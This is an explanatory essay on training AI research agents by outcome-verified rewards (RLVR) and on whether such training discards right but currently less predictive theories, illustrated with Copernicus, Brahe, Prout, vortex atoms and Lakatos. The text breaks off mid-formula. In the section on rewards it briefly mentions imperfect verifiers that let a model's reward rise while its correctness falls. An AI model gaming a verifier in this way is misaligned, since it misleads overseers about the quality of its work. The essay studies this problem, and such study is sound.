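# Outcome-verified training of AI researchers and theories that are right but currently less predictive

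## How AI researchers are trained on outcomes, and the argument that true ideas get lost

Outcome-verified training rewards an AI system only if its result passes a check. The check may be a program that tests code, a proof checker that goes through a mathematical argument line by line, or an experiment that returns a score. The system gets no reward for the reasoning behind its result or for a promising idea that has not yet produced results. AI companies train language models this way for mathematics and programming, and researchers have begun to use the same method to train and select AI systems that do scientific research.

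The history of science gives a reason to worry about this, because some theories that scientists now consider right, or at least much nearer the truth, once fitted the observations less well than their rivals did. Copernicus's astronomy of 1543 is the usual example. A researcher rewarded only for accurate predictions in the present might have dropped it. Whether AI researchers trained this way would drop the next such theory is partly a question about machine learning and partly an old question in the philosophy of science about when to keep working on an idea that predicts less well than its rivals.

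### What a research agent does

The AI researchers discussed here are agents, meaning language models (programs that learn to produce text from very large amounts of it) that can run code, start experiments and read the results before taking the next step. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as an autonomous research agent if it carries out at least one stage of research and chooses its own next action within that stage. The stages include finding an idea, reading the literature, running experiments, analysing the results, writing and reviewing. Some agents handle only one stage. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) describes The AI Scientist, which handles all of them, including a peer review of its own manuscript. One paper it wrote passed the first round of human review at a workshop of a major machine learning conference,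 though the workshop accepts 70% of submissions.

Inside the large laboratories, AI agents do a great deal of more mundane work. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research staff were running 3.1 working days of agent effort for every working day of their own. In November, OpenAI said that agents finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, as Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. Inventing a method is harder for them. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked recent models to find a training technique as good as one in a human-written paper that the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved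 15% of the human method's gain.

Autoresearch, a script of about 630 lines by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, is a simple example of a research agent. The agent receives a small program that trains a language model. It edits the program, trains the model for five minutes and checks a single measure of how well the model predicts text it did not train on. The agent keeps the edit if the result improves; otherwise it undoes the edit and tries another. *karpathy/autoresearch*, a description of the project, gives the pace as about twelve experiments an hour, or a hundred overnight.

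### Rewarding what passes

Unlike autoresearch, which selects edits and leaves the agent unchanged, training changes the agent. The main form of outcome-verified training for language models is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, define it as training against signals that a computer can check automatically, rather than against a model of what people prefer. Typical signals are whether a program passes its tests and whether the final number in a mathematical answer matches the known one.

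In a round of RLVR, the model typically receives a problem and produces a group of attempts, say eight. A verifier, the general name for whatever performs the check, marks each attempt 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail. The training algorithm then adjusts the model to make attempts like the passing ones more likely and attempts like the failing ones less likely. A common version compares each attempt with the average of its group. If two of the eight pass, the average is 0.25, so a pass is 0.75 above it and a fail is 0.25 below, and those differences set the direction and strength of the adjustment. As *F-GRPO* (2026) explains, the reward depends only on final correctness. A lucky guess therefore scores 1, while sound reasoning with a slip at the end scores 0, the same as nonsense.

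What the adjustment changes is the policy: the probability with which the model produces each possible answer, action or research idea. *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping* (2026) gives the standard notation. Write π(o | q) for the policy's probability of producing output o in response to question q, and V(q, o) for the verifier's mark. Training then pushes up

p(q) = Σ π(o | q) · V(q, o), summed over all possible outputs o,

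which is just the chance that a single attempt passes. No term in this sum stands for where an output came from or what might grow out of it later. Researchers disagree about whether raising p(q) gives a model new abilities or mainly makes it choose better among answers it could already produce; Tu and colleagues collect evidence for both views.

Verifiers vary a good deal in quality. Where no exact checker exists, a second model can mark each answer with a yes or no. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes this method and tries to refine it. Any imperfect verifier will sometimes reward a wrong answer, and *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) works out when this makes the reward rise while correctness falls. The loss of true theories is a separate problem, because even a verifier that measured the accuracy of planetary tables perfectly could have rewarded the wrong astronomical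 theory.

For research ideas, the verifier is usually an experiment on a benchmark, which is a fixed task with fixed data and an agreed scoring method. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a complete system of this kind in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*. One model, the ideator, proposes ideas in ordinary language. Another turns each idea into code, a cluster of processors runs the experiment, and the ideator receives the benchmark score as its reward. In one of their two tasks, the idea had to improve the training of a small language model within a fixed 25 minutes, and the reward was one divided by the model's prediction error at the end. *Learning to Ideate for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) reports a similar scheme for engineering problems. Training on rewards from executed code made a small ideator 11.5% better than the same model with prompting alone.

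The horizon of a reward is the time between someone trying an idea and the result coming in and counting. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts mathematics and program search, where checking a candidate costs almost nothing and is often instant, with biomedicine, where every test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. The horizon is partly a choice. A laboratory could wait ten years before deciding whether an idea deserved its reward, but it would then get only one round of training per decade.

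### Where ideas drop out

An idea can disappear at several points between a model and a scientific literature, and it is easy to run them together.

If a type of idea seldom earns a reward in training, the model becomes less likely to suggest it on any later project, for any user. When Si and colleagues trained their idea-generating model on benchmark scores, the average idea improved but the best idea did not, because the model settled on a few ideas that were easy to implement.

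Search within a single project can drop an idea while leaving the model exactly as it was. Autoresearch undoes any edit that fails to improve the number straight away, including one that would have paid off in combination with three later edits. Si and colleagues also tried a gentler method, in which half of each new batch consisted of variants on ideas that had already beaten the baseline and half had to be entirely new. Even there the share of new ideas shrank as the search went on. (As a way of getting results it worked. The search raised accuracy on a mathematics task from 48.0% to 69.4%.)

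The field as a whole also funds some lines of work, publishes some of them and scales up very few. People still make most of these choices. OpenAI reports that its staff set priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue, and that high-level planning makes up a minimal share of what its agents write. But agents have started to do some of the field's work too. In a twelve-week trial described in Maier's *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (2026), 936 agents from 35 laboratories shared a preprint server, reviewed one another's studies and founded a journal. Djajadikerta argues in *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* that automated scientists will tend to judge a new idea by its consistency with existing science, because they have no other measure, and that a real change of framework would score badly. The same essay cites a study of 41 million papers in which research that used AI covered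 a range of topics about 5% narrower than other research. The study looked at human scientists using AI tools, so the figure is relevant to the field's choice of topics but hardly at all to the training of models.

One possible loss is the content of a theory, such as the proposition that the Earth moves around the Sun. Written content is hard to destroy, and language models are trained on many old books. The risk is greater for ideas nobody has written down yet, because a model that never proposes an idea leaves no record of it for others to find.

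A model trained on outcomes can also lose the willingness to keep working on an idea while it looks weak. It could still explain a neglected hypothesis well when asked, but never choose to work on it for more than a day.

The last is variety across many agents. A group of stubborn agents would still cover very little ground if they were all stubborn about the same thing. Variety is easy to misjudge from outside. In *Beneath the Diff*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran an autoresearch loop for 500 rounds on each of four tasks and sorted the edits by purpose. The edits kept changing different lines of code throughout, but the number of distinct kinds of idea fell by 50 to 70%.

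### Patel's argument

The best-known version of the worry about lost theories is a 2026 essay by Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts an interview podcast popular among AI researchers. The essay, Dwarkesh Podcast's *RLVR might be disproportionately bad at science*, grew out of his interview with Michael Nielsen, a physicist and quantum computing pioneer, published on 7 April as Dwarkesh Podcast's *Michael Nielsen* (2026). Patel argues that checking a deep theory can take decades or centuries, and that in the meantime the check can be "weirdly hostile" to the right answer. He is responding to the view that AI should become unusually good at science because it improves fastest where results are quick to check, as in programming and mathematics, and scientific ideas can also be checked, by experiment.

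Set out in steps, the argument that outcome-verified training loses true theories looks like this:

1. Some true theories predict less well than their rivals for a long time.
2. No check available at the time picks them out.
3. Training on outcomes makes lower-scoring work rarer.
4. Nothing else restores it.

Therefore, training on outcomes systematically discards some true theories.

Patel states premises 1 and 2 outright. For premise 1, Patel cites Copernicus, whose system was less accurate than Ptolemy's and no simpler, and the chemist William Prout, whose 1815 hypothesis that atomic weights are whole numbers conflicted with chlorine's atomic weight of about 35.5. For premise 2, Patel cites Uranus and Mercury, which both strayed from their predicted paths. Astronomers guessed each time that an unseen planet was responsible, and nothing showed beforehand that only one guess was right. The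 guess about Uranus led them to Neptune. Mercury had no such planet disturbing it, and its deviation came from a fault in Newton's theory of gravity.

Premise 2 is about checks that could serve as a verifier, and human judgement may do better than those checks. Patel grants that early astronomers had some basis for choosing between theories. Copernicus had at least one advantage in 1543, because the apparent backward motion of the planets followed from his theory, whereas Ptolemy had to add it separately. (Tycho Brahe's later system, with the Sun circling the Earth, shared that advantage.) Patel also grants that scientists came round to the better theories well before the decisive measurements, and attributes this to some mixture of judgement and rules of thumb that nobody understands well enough to turn into a reward.

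Premises 3 and 4 are a reconstruction. Patel's own conclusion is more modest: one cannot easily train a model by reinforcement learning to make big conceptual breakthroughs. This is weaker than saying that training works against them. Patel comes closest to premise 3 in the Dwarkesh Podcast interview, in a remark about gradient descent, the step-by-step reduction of error by which neural networks learn. Moving from Ptolemy to Copernicus meant a change that did not improve accuracy locally, and Patel doubted that raw gradient descent would ever make it. A reader's reply to the Dwarkesh Podcast essay went further: "any verifier trained on existing data would have penalized the right answer." That is close to premise 3, provided the verifier scores a theory by how well it predicts now. A proof checker doesn't score theories that way, so the argument concerns theories about the world and largely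 doesn't apply to pure mathematics.

The conclusion depends on premise 4, because work that becomes rare in one model can stay common elsewhere. People might assign it, a differently trained model might propose it, or someone might teach models to recognise promise directly. Patel raised the last possibility with Nielsen, suggesting that if good taste in theories were always the same, developers could build it into AI systems and perhaps skip the slow check. Nielsen was doubtful, replying that science gets stuck exactly where the old methods and rules of thumb stop applying, and that it then needs many people trying different things.

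Patel's remedy is close to Nielsen's reply. Patel argues that a society of AI scientists will need individual agents with their own biases and hunches, which they pursue "unrelentingly for decades on end", and someone to keep dormant research programmes alive in case they turn out to matter. The model is Prout's followers, who blamed impurities in the samples, then tried fractions of whole numbers, and held out for most of a century until physicists discovered isotopes, atoms of one element with different weights. Ordinary chlorine is a mixture of two isotopes. Patel wants investment in all the competing programmes at once, and accepts that in practice this means a lot of researchers being "super unreasonable and obstinate" about their own. The proposal leaves the verifier unchanged and tries to make premise 4 false by supplying the disposition and the variety from elsewhere. Patel does not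 explain how an agent would become obstinate if its training had rewarded giving up on whatever scored badly.

The conclusion depends much on the word "systematically". Every way of choosing what to work on loses some true ideas, including those used in human science, so an occasional loss would prove little. For the loss to be systematic, ideas must be more likely to be dropped because they are currently less predictive, whether or not they are true, and this must hold across projects and fields. Most ideas that are less predictive are also wrong, so a filter that removes them is useful. But if premise 2 holds, the filter cannot treat the few right ones differently.

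For the field to lose an idea, every laboratory also has to drop it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of ten laboratories drops the same lagging idea with probability 0.9. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten drop it is 0.9^10, or about 35%. If all ten use the same model with the same training, and so decide alike, the chance is 90%.

The argument also requires the loss to last, since an idea that disappears for a year and returns with the next instrument delays science by only a year. In Patel's cases the wait was much longer, some 85 years for Prout and about two thousand for Aristarchus, who put the Sun at the centre in the third century BC. His critics reasonably asked why the stars did not appear to shift as the Earth moved. They do shift, but by so little that nobody measured it until 1838.

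## Theories that were right while they predicted less well

Patel's first premise is that some true theories predict less well than their rivals for a long time. The main examples are the theories of Copernicus and Prout. Neither theory was true as its author stated it, and historians disagree about whether Copernicus's theory predicted less well than Ptolemy's.

### What "right" can mean

Copernicus described the planets as moving on circles, with larger circles carrying smaller ones, but they move on ellipses. If "right" means true, Copernicus was wrong, and so were most of the other scientists who might be listed here.

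Perhaps "right" means closer to the truth than the rival. The philosopher Karl Popper called this closeness verisimilitude, and the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos describes it as the difference between a theory's true content and its false content. Lakatos remarks that nobody can tell whether verisimilitude rises or falls from one theory to the next. In 1974 the logicians Pavel Tichý and David Miller each proved that, on Popper's main definition, one false theory is never closer to the truth than another. Copernicus's and Ptolemy's theories were both false, so the definition cannot rank them.

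On a third reading, a theory was right if later theories kept part of it. Kepler and Newton kept Copernicus's moving Earth, but in effect they also kept a piece of Ptolemy. In Ptolemy's model, the centre of a planet's main circle lies a little to one side of the Earth, and the motion along the circle looks steady only from the equant, a point the same distance beyond the centre on the far side. In Kepler's model, a planet moves on an ellipse with the Sun at one of its two foci, and it speeds up as it nears the Sun. Waldmann (2011) points out that when the ellipse is nearly a circle, the motion looks almost steady from the other, empty focus. Ptolemy's equant does nearly the same job as that focus. The departure from steady motion is at most about e²/4 radians, where e is the eccentricity of the orbit (0 for a circle, about 0.093 for Mars). For Mars that is 7 or 8 arcminutes (sixtieths of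 a degree) as seen from the Sun.

Copernicus replaced Ptolemy's equant with extra small circles because the equant broke the rule that heavenly motion must be uniform about its centre. His account of how planets speed up and slow down was therefore less neat than Ptolemy's, even though he had a better idea of what they orbit.

It therefore makes more sense to call a claim right than a whole theory. Here, a theory counts as right if its central claim, the one its rivals denied, survives in later science. Copernicus's theory qualifies because the Earth goes round the Sun. Prout's qualifies more loosely, because atoms share common building blocks and this brings their weights close to whole numbers. The test requires hindsight, so nobody could have applied it when Copernicus published in 1543. It is still suitable here because the worry about training is that the reward is given before that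 hindsight is available.

### Four ways to fall behind

"Predicting less well" can also mean several things. In the simplest case, two theories predict where Mars will be on a given night, and one is further off.

A theory can also conflict with an observation because something else that everybody believes is false. A verifier marks this as a failure too, because it tests the theory together with all the background assumptions needed to make the prediction, and the result doesn't show whether the theory or one of those assumptions is wrong.

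Sometimes a theory makes no distinctive prediction that anyone can yet test. It then predicts as well as its rival, and a reward for accuracy gives no reason to prefer either.

Finally, the tools may be immature. The instruments may be too coarse, or the mathematics too undeveloped for the theory to yield a number at all, and the score then mostly reflects the tools. (Neural networks spent decades in roughly this condition, waiting for data and fast processors.)

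Strictly speaking, a theory predicts less well than its rival only in the plainest case, when it fits the same data worse. Most of the well-known stories involve the other cases.

### Copernicus, Ptolemy and Brahe

If the Earth moves, the stars should appear to shift over the course of a year, an effect called parallax. According to the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, Athenians of the second century BC dismissed Aristarchus because nobody could see this shift. Aristarchus lived a century earlier, and so little of the ancient debate survives that it's hard to say how much the missing parallax counted. In the main surviving report, Archimedes writes that Aristarchus made the sphere of the stars so large that the Earth's whole orbit was like a point beside it, which correctly explains why nobody could see parallax.

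Explaining the missing parallax by the distance of the stars also required that distance to be very large. A star at distance d, in units of the distance from the Earth to the Sun, shifts by at most about 2/d radians over half a year. The best instruments before the telescope could measure to about one arcminute, or 1/3,438 of a radian. For the shift to go undetected, d had to be greater than about 6,900. Saturn, the outermost planet then known, is at about 9.5. Anyone who believed that the Earth moves therefore had to accept an empty space reaching more than 700 times as far out as Saturn, with no evidence for it except that the theory required it. The star on which Friedrich Bessel finally measured a parallax in 1838 is roughly 700,000 units away. The false background assumption was that the stars lie not far beyond the planets, and the instruments were about a hundred times too coarse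 to show that it was wrong.

The more common charge against Copernicus is that his model was less accurate than Ptolemy's. Patel calls this well known, and the economist Gregory Mankiw wrote much the same in 1990. Historians have been more cautious, and have changed their minds. In 1957 Thomas Kuhn judged the Copernican tables measurably better for most purposes, but in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) he held that Copernicus was no more accurate than Ptolemy. The historian of astronomy Owen Gingerich then used modern calculations of sixteenth-century planetary positions to plot the errors in the predictions of the time. His *"Crisis" versus Aesthetic in the Copernican Revolution* (1975) reports errors of about the same size before and after Copernicus. For Mars they reached about 5 degrees in both cases, ten times the width of the full Moon.

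Gingerich also refutes the claim, which Patel repeats, that Ptolemy's followers spent centuries adding corrective epicycles, the small circles that ride on larger ones. The tables in use around 1500 used Ptolemy's original scheme, with a single epicycle for each outer planet and almost all of his numbers. Patel is right about simplicity, since by Gingerich's count Copernicus needed 18 circles for the motions in longitude and Ptolemy needed 15.

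The notebooks of the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe are the closest thing the sixteenth century had to a verifier. Between 1564 and 1601, Brahe repeatedly compared observed positions with the predictions of both theories, usually taking Ptolemy's from the Alfonsine tables and Copernicus's from the Prutenic tables of 1551. Inference's *Ptolemy versus Copernicus* collects these comparisons, and adding up its tables gives the score below. Longitude is a body's position along the zodiac, and latitude is its distance above or below the Sun's yearly path.

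| What Brahe compared | Comparisons | Ptolemy closer | Copernicus closer | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longitude of Mars, Jupiter, Saturn | 148 | 30 | 116 | 2 |
| Longitude of Sun, Mercury, Venus | 135 | 84 | 46 | 5 |
| Longitude of Moon | 18 | 8 | 10 | 0 |
| Latitude of Mars, Jupiter, Saturn | 132 | 84 | 46 | 2 |
| Latitude of Mercury, Venus, Moon | 66 | 34 | 30 | 2 |
| All | 499 | 240 | 248 | 11 |

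The essay in Inference concludes that Copernicus was superior on balance, and that astronomers had a purely observational reason to adopt the new theory. Copernicus won in longitude by 172 to 122, but Ptolemy won in latitude by 118 to 76. Copernicus's overall lead of 8 in 499 is a draw, particularly since Brahe's comparisons come in clusters of neighbouring nights and so are far from independent.

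A reward based on these data would have depended on which positions were tested and how errors were scored, choices that nobody would have thought important. A benchmark of Mars longitudes gives Copernicus 51 wins out of 59, and one of solar longitudes gives Ptolemy 54 out of 73. Between February and April 1600, Brahe checked Saturn's longitude fifteen times, and Ptolemy came closer every time, though never by more than 5 arcminutes. When Copernicus was closer on Saturn, the median margin was about two degrees. A verifier that measured the size of the errors would therefore have favored Copernicus on Saturn much more than one that counted wins. Astronomers of the time had some idea that the comparison depended on the planet. In 1569 Cyprian von Leowitz, who published tables of his own, told Brahe that Copernicus did better on the outer planets and Ptolemy on the inner ones.

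None of these comparisons tested whether the Earth moves. Counterbalance's *Two Mythological Arguments* explains that Ptolemy's and Copernicus's systems are nearly equivalent geometrically, so putting the Sun in the centre does not by itself make predictions more accurate. Some of Copernicus's advantage may have come from newer numbers, since the Alfonsine tables still used Ptolemy's.

Brahe's system, published in 1588, is a better example than Ptolemy's. In it, the planets circle the Sun while the Sun circles a stationary Earth. It is Copernicus's system with the Earth held still and everything else moving around it. This change leaves the direction of every planet as seen from the Earth unchanged, so no table of planetary positions, however accurate, could distinguish the two systems. But Brahe's system required neither stellar parallax nor a vast empty gulf between the planets and the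 stars. It also didn't require a heavy Earth to spin and fly through space, which the physics of the time gave good reason to reject. Scientific American's *The Case against Copernicus* argues that Brahe's system fitted the available data better than Copernicus's did.

So a verifier in 1590 that covered both planets and stars would have scored Copernicus and Ptolemy nearly equal on the planets, and would have ranked Brahe above Copernicus. This is a real instance of premise 1, but with Brahe as the rival instead of Ptolemy. The right claim lost because of a false assumption about the stars, not because its planetary tables were poor.

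In 1610 Galileo saw Venus go through a full set of phases like the Moon's. In Ptolemy's system Venus always stays between the Earth and the Sun, so it should never look nearly full. This observation, made 67 years after Copernicus's book, decided between his system and Ptolemy's. University of Hawaii's *The Copernican Episode* quotes the historian Mark Graubard, who stresses that it did not rule out Brahe's system. Kepler's ellipses, published from 1609, removed the large errors in the tables, but they work equally well in a system where the Earth stays still. James Bradley detected the Earth's motion in the 1720s from a small yearly tilt in the direction of starlight, more than a century before 1838, when Patel says a strict falsificationist could first have known that Brahe was wrong. By Bradley's time few astronomers needed persuading, because Newton's theory of gravity had left no plausible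 way for the massive Sun to circle the much lighter Earth.

Copernicus's scheme had a different advantage in 1543, which was that it fixed the sizes of the planets' orbits relative to one another. Ptolemy's scheme left them arbitrary, because an astronomer could enlarge or shrink the whole arrangement of circles for any one planet without changing any predicted direction. In Copernicus's scheme, the backward loop that a planet makes in the sky reflects the Earth's own motion, and the size of the loop fixes the planet's distance. Gingerich thinks Copernicus was most struck by how this linked the orbits together. Copernicus compared the older astronomy to a monster put together from well-drawn limbs of different bodies. A reward for accurate predicted positions would not have counted this linkage in his theory's favor.

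### Prout's whole numbers

Prout's case is almost the reverse. Here better measurements made a partly right idea look steadily worse for most of a century.

Prout's anonymous paper of 1815 took the weight of hydrogen as the unit, and the evidence that other elements had whole-number weights was poor even then. Giunta (2003), in *Prout's hypothesis*, lists the gas densities other chemists had measured. Dividing each by the density of hydrogen gives 13.3 for nitrogen, 15.1 for oxygen and 34.0 for chlorine. Prout adjusted the densities, and the ratios became 14, 16 and 36. By modern standards the adjustments were about right for nitrogen and oxygen but too large for chlorine, whose atomic weight is 35.45. A verifier in 1815 using the measured densities would have failed the hypothesis on nitrogen and passed it on chlorine, which later became the standard objection to it. Classic Chemistry's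 *Prout's hypothesis*, a commentary on the same data, puts the uncertainty in the chlorine ratio at about half a unit, so the pass would have meant little. Judging the paper by its reasoning would hardly have helped it. Classic Chemistry's *Elements and Atoms* reports that the historian William Brock, who wrote a largely sympathetic book on Prout, found the paper's overall effect to be one of "intellectual confusion".

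Prout denied that there were any exceptions to his hypothesis and put chlorine's atomic weight at exactly 36. The usual story, in which he knew that some elements did not fit and blamed impure samples, comes from Lakatos, who admits in a footnote that it is a rational reconstruction "rather than actual history".

*Researches on the Mutual Relations of Atomic Weights*, an 1860 paper by the Belgian chemist Jean Stas, gives the real sequence. At first, almost all chemists in England accepted the hypothesis, while those in Germany and France followed the Swedish chemist Berzelius in rejecting it. Edward Turner's analyses disagreed with it in 1833, but new measurements of carbon in 1839–40 agreed with it very well. In 1842 and 1843, the Swiss chemist Marignac found that chlorine did not fit and suggested that the true unit might be half a hydrogen atom. In 1857, the French chemist Dumas also allowed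 quarters of a hydrogen atom.

A match is weaker evidence when the unit is smaller, because it is more likely to happen by chance. Suppose, for illustration, that a chemist can measure a weight to within 0.05. A weight chosen at random has a 10% chance of falling that close to a multiple of 1, and a 40% chance of falling that close to a multiple of 0.25. The hypothesis passed more tests with smaller units because it had lost most of its content.

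Stas started with what he called "an almost absolute confidence" in Prout's principle, and measured the same elements by several routes. His weight for lead agreed with the principle when he derived it through carbon, but conflicted with it when he used nitrogen or sulphur. After years of work, he concluded that the principle was "a pure illusion". Marignac replied that the experiments might be perfectly exact and the methods behind them still imperfect. Scientific American's *Atomic Weights* does list errors in Stas's technique. In his earlier work, for example, he ignored the small amount of silver chloride that dissolves in water. Correcting such errors did not make the results fit Prout's principle, because chlorine's atomic weight really is about 35.45.

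Both sides wrongly assumed, as chemists had since Dalton, that all atoms of an element weigh the same. *Isotopes and Atomic Weights* describes this assumption as an article of scientific faith for more than a century. About three quarters of chlorine atoms have a weight near 35 and one quarter near 37, which gives an average of 0.75 × 35 + 0.25 × 37 = 35.5. Chemical purification could not separate these isotopes because they behave almost identically in chemical reactions. Frederick Soddy, who helped discover isotopes, compared the chemists' hard-won figures to the average weight of a collection of bottles, some full and some partly empty.

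A verifier would have scored Prout's hypothesis as uncertain in 1815, mixed in the 1840s and failed in 1860. More accurate weighing would only have confirmed the failure, so waiting longer for the same kind of check would not have helped.

The story supports obstinacy less clearly than Patel suggests. William Crookes, a later sympathiser, guessed in 1886 that some atomic weights were averages, but his detailed theories of how this came about were wrong. The solution came after 1910 from research on radioactivity, and Lakatos calls the solution a side-result of a distant line of work. Prout's followers kept the question alive, but it's much less clear that physicists needed them to find isotopes.

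Stas was right that the weights he measured have no common divisor, and Prout's law as Prout stated it is still false. The law survives only as an approximation for individual isotopes, whose weights lie within about 1% of whole numbers because their nuclei consist of protons and neutrons of nearly equal mass.

A looser check might have supported Prout's idea. On modern values, 16 of the 20 lightest elements have atomic weights within 0.1 of a whole number, where chance alone would give about 4. Chlorine rules out an exact whole-number law, but the weights easily pass a test for a tendency towards whole numbers. A 1901 paper in a leading physics journal was titled *On the tendency of the atomic weights to approximate to whole numbers*. Premise 2, that no available check picks out the true theory, is therefore doubtful in Prout's case, because chemists had data that favoured his idea if they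 tested for a tendency.

### Vortex atoms

Physicists of the same period also persisted with the vortex theory of the atom, an elegant theory of matter that never overcame its difficulties. Helge Kragh's *The Vortex Atom* (2002) is the main history of it.

In January 1867 the Scottish physicist Peter Guthrie Tait showed William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, a device for making smoke rings. Kelvin connected them with a theorem Hermann von Helmholtz had proved in 1858, that a closed ring of whirling fluid can never be created or destroyed in a frictionless fluid. Within weeks Kelvin proposed that atoms are such rings, in a fluid that fills all space. The idea was attractive because it explained why atoms last for ever. Different knots and links could also account for the different elements, and the vibrations of the rings for the colours of light each element gives out. Kelvin suggested that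 sodium, which has a pair of yellow lines in its spectrum, might be two linked rings.

James Clerk Maxwell, the leading theorist of the day, praised the theory for leaving its supporters nothing to adjust. Once the rings were moving, the laws of the fluid determined everything else. This was an even stronger recommendation than Copernicus had. More than a dozen British physicists and mathematicians worked on the theory.

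The vortex theory of atoms had a little success. In a prize essay published in 1883, J. J. Thomson (no relation to William Thomson) calculated that up to six vortices spaced evenly around a circle are stable and seven are not. He argued from this that no atom could combine with more than six others, which was true of the known gases. But the theory gave the wrong combining powers for nitrogen and phosphorus. Also in 1883, Osborne Reynolds, an expert on fluids, proposed a decisive test. Sound in a gas cannot travel faster than the gas's particles, and vortex rings slow down as they gain energy. Sound should therefore travel more slowly in hot gas, but it travels faster.

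The theory's defenders gave answers like those of Prout's followers. George FitzGerald, an Irish physicist, pointed out in 1896 that an atom might be a thick ring, a sphere or something worm-like, and that some of these speed up as they gain energy. Tait had blamed the mathematics, and reckoned that fully analysing one collision between two rings might occupy Europe's best mathematicians for two or three generations. This was not unreasonable, since Copernicus's idea had also needed mathematics that only arrived with Kepler. Kelvin tried for years to prove that the rings were stable, and around 1887 decided that they were not. Others defended the theory for another decade, and in 1903 the American physicist Albert Michelson still thought that it "ought to be true even if it is not". Kragh calls the theory's end "abandonment by exhaustion", and finds that no experiment ever clearly refuted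 it.

A verifier would have had little to score in 1867, but from 1883 it would have clearly failed the theory for its error on the speed of sound. The theory was wrong, so that low score would have been correct, and rewarding results alone would have spared some very able people fifteen years of work on it.

It would still have had some drawbacks. Tait's attempt to classify atoms led to the first serious tables of knots, and knot theory is now a substantial branch of mathematics. J. J. Thomson reused the stability calculations in 1904 for a model of the atom made of electrons, and Kragh argues that the vortex picture was indispensable to Thomson's discovery of the electron in 1897. Work on a false theory can produce useful results, so the value of pursuing lagging theories doesn't depend only on the proportion that turn out to be right.

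### What a list of winners leaves out

That proportion still matters, but we can't estimate it from the stories of Copernicus and Prout, which people tell because the theories were eventually accepted. Drawing conclusions only from cases that passed some selection is called survivorship bias, and here it can make the estimate wrong by a very large factor.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1,000 theories have at some time predicted less well than a rival, and that 10 of them were right. Writers remember 8 of those 10, because each makes a good story, but only 12 of the 990 that were wrong. Someone who reads all the histories finds 20 lagging theories, 8 of them right, and sees a success rate of 40% when the true rate is 1%. The famous cases show that a right theory can lag, but anyone deciding what to work on needs to know how likely a lagging theory is to be right, and no number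 of famous cases can establish that.

Failed theories are easy enough to find. Danny Reviews' *Higher Speculations*, a review of a later book by Kragh, mentions Descartes's attempt to explain all of nature by whirling matter, Roger Boscovich's theory of everything built from point particles, and Friedrich Schelling's philosophy of nature. Another example is the planet Vulcan, which astronomers invented to explain Mercury's orbit. But somebody thought these theories were worth writing about, and ordinary failures left much less of a record.

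The list of winners is also biased in the other direction, because it omits right ideas that everyone dropped and nobody revived. Patel's argument is about these losses. There could be few or many of them, and we can't count them directly from the historical record.

A fairer sample would include every theory that trailed its rivals on a given date and follow each one forward, whether or not it later proved right. For theories of matter in 1883, that would include Prout's hypothesis and the vortex atom. Both were attempts to reduce all the elements to one underlying thing, both had failed a serious test, and both had able defenders who blamed the methods or the mathematics. J. J. Thomson was drawn to both together. The vortex atom had the better reputation among physicists, and Maxwell had praised it. More atomic weights fell close to whole numbers than chance could explain, which supported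 Prout's hypothesis.

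## Lakatos on progressive and degenerating research programmes

Premise 2 of Patel's argument is that no check available at the time can identify the true theory. The checks considered so far compare a theory with the data at a single moment. Imre Lakatos proposed judging a theory by its record over years, especially by how its supporters repair it when it fails. If a good record is a sign that a theory is right, premise 2 is false, and a developer might be able to reward it.

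### Core, belt and plan

Lakatos set out his account in an essay in Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (1970). The essay starts from the problem that a prediction may fail because a background assumption is wrong rather than the theory, as both Copernicus and Prout found.

Lakatos argued that scientists decide in advance to protect a theory's central claims, the "hard core", and to change the assumptions around them, the "protective belt". For Newton's theory, the core is the laws of motion and gravity, and the belt includes the masses and positions of the planets. Lakatos called the rule against blaming the core the "negative heuristic". The "positive heuristic" is a rough plan for improving the belt. Newton began with one point-like planet circling a fixed Sun. This model broke his own third law, so he let both bodies move round their common centre of gravity.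 He then added more planets, gave the bodies size, and let the planets pull on one another. No observation prompted the early steps. Newton knew his first models were false and roughly how he would replace them, so a mismatch with the data would have taught him little.

A research programme is a series of theories built on one core. It is theoretically progressive if each new version predicts a novel fact, one that earlier knowledge made unlikely or ruled out. It is empirically progressive if some of these predictions come true. Lakatos wanted every new version to add predictions, but he asked for confirmation only occasionally, because several predictions may fail before one succeeds. A programme that fails either test is degenerating. Typically, its supporters explain results only after other people have found them. Lakatos called a repair ad hoc if it predicted nothing new, if all its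 new predictions failed, or if it had no connection with the programme's plan.

Such judgements take time. Lakatos dismissed the "utopian idea of instant rationality", the hope of judging a theory's merit from current evidence alone, and he wanted scientists to shelter a young programme from an established rival for a while. His example was the kinetic theory of heat, which explains heat as the motion of atoms. For decades it seemed to lag behind a theory that did not rely on atoms, and it overtook that theory only in 1905, when Einstein used it to explain Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny particles in a liquid.

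Truth is not part of any of these definitions. In a 1971 paper reprinted in *Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, Lakatos accepted that connecting progress with closeness to the truth required a further assumption, for which he had no proof.

### Bohr's atom

In 1913 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr proposed that electrons circle the nucleus only in certain orbits, and that an atom emits light when an electron drops from one orbit to another. According to Maxwell's well-confirmed theory of electromagnetism, a circling electron should radiate constantly and spiral into the nucleus. Bohr assumed that it doesn't, and left the contradiction unresolved. A verifier that checked new theories for consistency with established physics would have rejected his theory.

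But the theory gave numbers. For hydrogen, the wavelength λ of the light is given by

1/λ = R(1/n₁² − 1/n₂²),

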